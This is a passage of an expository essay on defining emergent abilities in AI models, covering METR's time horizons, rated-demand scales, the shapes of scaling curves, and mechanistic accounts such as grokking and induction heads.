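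The data do not determine which class of predictors to use. A benchmark builder who wants a hard test can choose a weak class, just as a developer who wants to show a jump can choose a pessimistic trend line. Under the class of all possible functions, an encrypted message is as easy to read as plain text, so that class is not neutral. The definition of epiplexity emergence requires only that some suitable pair of budgets exists, so it does not name particular observers. But Finzi and colleagues still had to choose running time as the resource to limit and program length as the measure of structure. They note that one could limit memory instead.

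A measure defined by a fixed class of predictors also becomes less useful over time, as a frozen baseline does. The amount of BERT-usable information in SNLI is as well defined now as it was in 2021, but few people still need to know what is hard for BERT.

The intended use can narrow the choice. If a company wants to know whether its encrypted records are safe from a criminal group with a million dollars to spend on computing, the relevant class is what that group could run, and a result for a smaller budget would be falsely reassuring. Even then, the company has to forecast what a million dollars will buy in five years.

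## Definitions that do not refer to a predictor

A definition can also leave out predictors and refer instead to a level that a model reaches, the shape of a results curve, or a structure inside the model that performs the task. The test for each is whether the label would still apply if someone had forecast the result perfectly.

### Success at a stated level

The "jump" in the opening example disappears once the forecaster adopts the odds rule. But "The model answers 40% of these questions correctly, with one attempt each" stays true whatever anyone expected. A complete statement of this kind specifies the task, how reliably the model performs it, and the conditions, such as the tools and time allowed.

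METR's time horizon extends the idea to tasks of many lengths. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Human experts attempt most of them under the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, t. An AI agent then makes six runs at every task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

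ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, and α and β come from the fit. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes. The 50% horizon is then 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For 80% reliability the left side is 1.39, which gives 26 minutes. Both figures describe the same agent on the same tasks, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its reliability level. The chance of success can also differ widely between tasks whose length is near the 50% horizon. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

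METR describes the horizon as the task length at which an agent is "predicted" to succeed half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it through the agent's true average success rate on tasks of each length, drawn from a stated source. The fitted curve only estimates that rate, so a better curve would correct the estimate without changing the horizon itself. The fit also does not use release dates, so a model's horizon does not depend on a trend line over time.

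Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the update's main results, which are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. METR had warned in May that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the new set includes much longer tasks.

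The conditions matter as much as the reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from a capability index were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain some of the gap. But even two accurate horizons can differ greatly if one covers self-contained problems with automatic scoring and the other covers messy research inside a company. They conflict only if both are reported without their conditions, as if they measured the same thing.

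### When the scale moves

A time horizon can change when the set of tasks changes, but not when forecasts improve. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 older models. The table gives results for four of them, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
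| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a small part to new testing software. Because the horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR accepts that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity. A statement such as "GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes" therefore has to name the version of the task set. METR could not update the estimates for every model, partly because some models were no longer available.

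The human times are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time.

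Equal steps on the scale may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, modelling difficulty as a flexible curve of human completion time instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily for longer tasks.

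A model's ability level can be defined by rated difficulty instead of human time. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 scales, such as quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and runs to 5 or more. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every question, and the researchers plot the tested model's success rate against the rated demand. The tested model's ability on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

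For example, suppose a model's results on quantitative reasoning are as follows.

| Rated demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 98% | 90% | 70% | 35% | 8% |

The success rate passes 50% at a demand of about 3.6, if the log-odds fall linearly between levels 3 and 4. This model would score 90% on a test of level-2 questions and 35% on a test of level-4 questions, but its ability would be 3.6 on either. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the ratings. A model may also fail a question rated 2 for reasoning because the question requires obscure knowledge, so the curve should use only questions on which no other demand is rated higher than reasoning.

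How far each scale moves depends on where its difficulties come from.

| Scale | Source of the difficulties | When testers add a model | When testers add tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, separate curve for each model | Human completion times | Other models keep their levels | Levels can shift |
| Time horizon, slope shared between models | Human completion times, with a slope fitted to all models | All levels can shift | Levels can shift |
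| Rated demands | A rubric and a rater | Other models keep their levels | Old questions keep their ratings, but levels can shift |
| Capability index | The models' own scores | All levels can shift | All levels can shift |

A capability index is only partly stable, even though its definition doesn't refer to a forecast, because it estimates difficulty from AI results. Time horizons and rated demands are more stable because they measure difficulty independently of those results. Rated demands still depend on the language model that rates them, and replacing it with a newer one could change the ratings of every question at once.

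### The shape of a curve

People who call an ability sudden often mean that a curve bends at a change point or has a steep stretch between two flat ones. The curve would have the same shape even if someone had forecast it perfectly.

Suppose five models are trained with 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the odds of a right answer grow tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who knows this rule and the first model's score can predict the other four scores exactly.

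| Training compute | Forecast | Score | Log-odds | Position on an ordinary compute axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Known | 1% | −4.6 | 0.01% of the way along |
| 10²² | 9% | 9% | −2.3 | 0.1% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 10²⁴ | 91% | 91% | 2.3 | 10% |
| 10²⁵ | 99% | 99% | 4.6 | 100% |

Every residual is zero, yet the score rises by 82 points over a hundredfold increase in compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the scores form an S-shaped curve, while the log-odds form a straight line with no steep stretch. On a linear compute axis, half of the rise happens in the first hundredth of the plot, and the curve looks like rapid early gains followed by a long levelling-off.

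A definition by shape therefore has to specify the metric and both axes. Defining the width of the rise, for instance as "from below 10% to above 90% within a hundredfold increase in compute", partly avoids this problem. The models above meet that condition however the plot is drawn, but someone still has to choose the two percentages and the hundredfold limit.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a change point in a fixed metric. OpenAI had published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on one held-out set of its own code. The results fit two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the change point and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. The change point depends only on the measured losses, so a forecaster who had predicted the acceleration would still find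 it.

The break might still disappear if loss were plotted against something other than time. If loss falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute, and OpenAI's compute grew threefold a year before the break, it would have had to grow about 2,400-fold a year afterwards to keep the loss on one straight line against compute. Compute alone is therefore unlikely to explain the break. A shift in the training text towards code like OpenAI's could bend the line with far less growth in compute. The later line also covers less than a year, so a single large drop in loss could produce much of its slope.

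Whether a distribution has two peaks also depends on the axis. Suppose the log-odds of success across many training runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Converted to scores, 23% of the runs fall below 10%, another 23% lie above 90%, and only 5% lie between 45% and 55%. A histogram of the scores therefore has two peaks, although the log-odds have only one. This is a reason to check such clusters under a second metric, as Zhao and colleagues did when different random seeds gave different abilities.

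The shape of a performance curve is also limited evidence of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. The paper points out that ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence of emergence in a neural network. A program that works only once its last part is in place would also improve suddenly, without anything emerging in the paper's sense.

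### Structures that perform the task

A definition by mechanism is based on the structure that causes the change in results. The clearest example comes from grokking. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that small networks could learn all their training examples, stay near chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get the new ones right.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers modulo 113, which is like reading a clock with 113 hours: 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of all pairs. The finished network represented each number n by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πkn/113, for a handful of values of k. It then combined the angles for the inputs a and b, and scored each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

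cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term equals 1 when c is the right answer. If c is wrong by one, the term is 0.998 for k = 1 but −0.94 for k = 50. Adding terms with different k therefore makes the right answer stand out.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could build progress measures, numbers computed from a model's internals that change gradually as the mechanism forms. One was the loss when they kept only the sines and cosines that the finished network uses. Another was the loss on the training examples when they removed those components. Both measures showed the general method developing over thousands of passes through the data, while the score on new examples barely moved. That score improved suddenly when a training penalty on large weights removed the answers the network had memorized.

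The circuit would have existed even if someone watching these measures had forecast the improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports further support for the mechanism. Another team explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one that works with smaller weights. They predicted from this that, under suitable training, a network could also lose its general ability or acquire only part of it, and then observed both. The survey cautions that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to the pretraining of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the weight penalty and the number of passes over the data.

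Induction heads are components of language models that look back at earlier tokens to continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A B C and later A B again, an induction head finds the first occurrence and raises the probability the model gives to C as the next token. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tracked the formation of these heads with an in-context learning score, the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which measures what the model gains from the extra context. The score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as the heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

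The timing could have been a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form. Single-layer models, which otherwise never acquire this kind of learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is much better evidence than removing the heads from a finished model, which shows only that it depends on them.

The mechanism can form gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads developed the behaviour slowly and their combined effect produced the sharp change. Work from 2025 on how models learn facts found, by contrast, that the circuits for recall formed while performance was still on a plateau, and rapid improvement followed. A 2026 method called POLCA, which groups training examples whose losses fall together, recovered concepts that models learned abruptly even though the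 overall loss curve showed no visible sign of it.

Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, as the survey stresses. Researchers first study the finished mechanism and then look for its beginnings in earlier saved copies of the model. Among the few exceptions are the forecasts of induction that researchers fixed before testing them on other models. The order of discovery matters a great deal for giving a warning, but not for defining an ability, since the circuit is there whether researchers find it early or late.

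### Emergence without surprise

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergence" in language models for changes of this internal kind. They require at least coarse-graining, in which a few large-scale variables replace many small ones and still predict what the system does. In fluid dynamics, their example, an engineer can describe a flow by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule, because the large-scale description makes most of the molecular detail irrelevant. The description must also be a compression, shorter than an account of all the parts.

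Krakauer and colleagues nearly reverse the role of prediction in the 2022 definition. Under that definition, an ability is emergent because a forecast fails, whereas for them it is emergent partly because a simpler description succeeds. A better forecast of benchmark scores would not invalidate that description, but new evidence could still overturn the label, for instance by showing that the supposed large-scale variables omit something the model relies on.

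OthelloGPT shows how demanding the requirement is. This network, trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues treat it as a possible case of emergence through compression. But a later analysis described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than it first seemed, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. They consider the case for emergence incomplete for all the kinds of claim they review: sudden improvements with scale, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal models of the world.

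They do not remove surprise entirely, since they list among the assumptions behind a claim of sudden improvement that the ability is unexpected given the training data and the model's size. They also argue that the more knowledge about the world language already contains, the weaker any claim of emergence becomes, because training may have copied that knowledge into the model piece by piece. This second argument does not need to mention expectations, because copying would leave no compact description to find.

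The philosopher Vladimír Havlík also objects to definitions by unpredictability, though he reaches a different conclusion about language models. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025), he calls them "too phenomenological" because they describe how results look from outside and ignore what produces them. He argues that if people had only ever built very large models, they could not call any ability emergent by comparing large models with small ones, yet the abilities would still exist and have causes. He is equally wary of defining emergence by how steep a curve is.

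Havlík considers the abilities emergent because they belong to the whole network and nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of single neurons. He points to the networks' extreme sensitivity. In one experiment, changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ affected the trained network as much as starting again from completely different weights. This view covers abilities that improve smoothly as well as those that jump, so it can't separate the abilities that surprised people in 2022 from any others, a distinction Havlík would not want it to make.

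Havlík's claim that deduction is impossible is harder to defend. Nanda and colleagues recovered a method of addition from a network's weights and used it to explain the network's answers. Havlík doubts that a detailed account of neurons could ever yield the general ability in a model of realistic complexity, and nobody has shown that it can for large language models. But his claim, like Broad's about chemistry, is open to refutation by any later analysis that succeeds. Krakauer and colleagues' requirement is safer because finding the mechanism would help to meet it.

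### What each definition leaves out

Researchers understand the mechanisms behind few abilities, and understand them best in small networks. Outsiders can't look for the circuits GPT-3 uses for addition because they don't have its weights. A mechanism found in one model is weak evidence about another, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that an explanation of one trained network need not hold at another stage of its training or in a network trained separately. If two models add correctly by different methods, a definition by mechanism puts them in different categories, and that difference may not matter to someone who only wants correct sums.

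Levels are available for almost any testable model, but they do not measure surprise. A safety team therefore still needs a record of its own forecasts to decide how much margin to leave.
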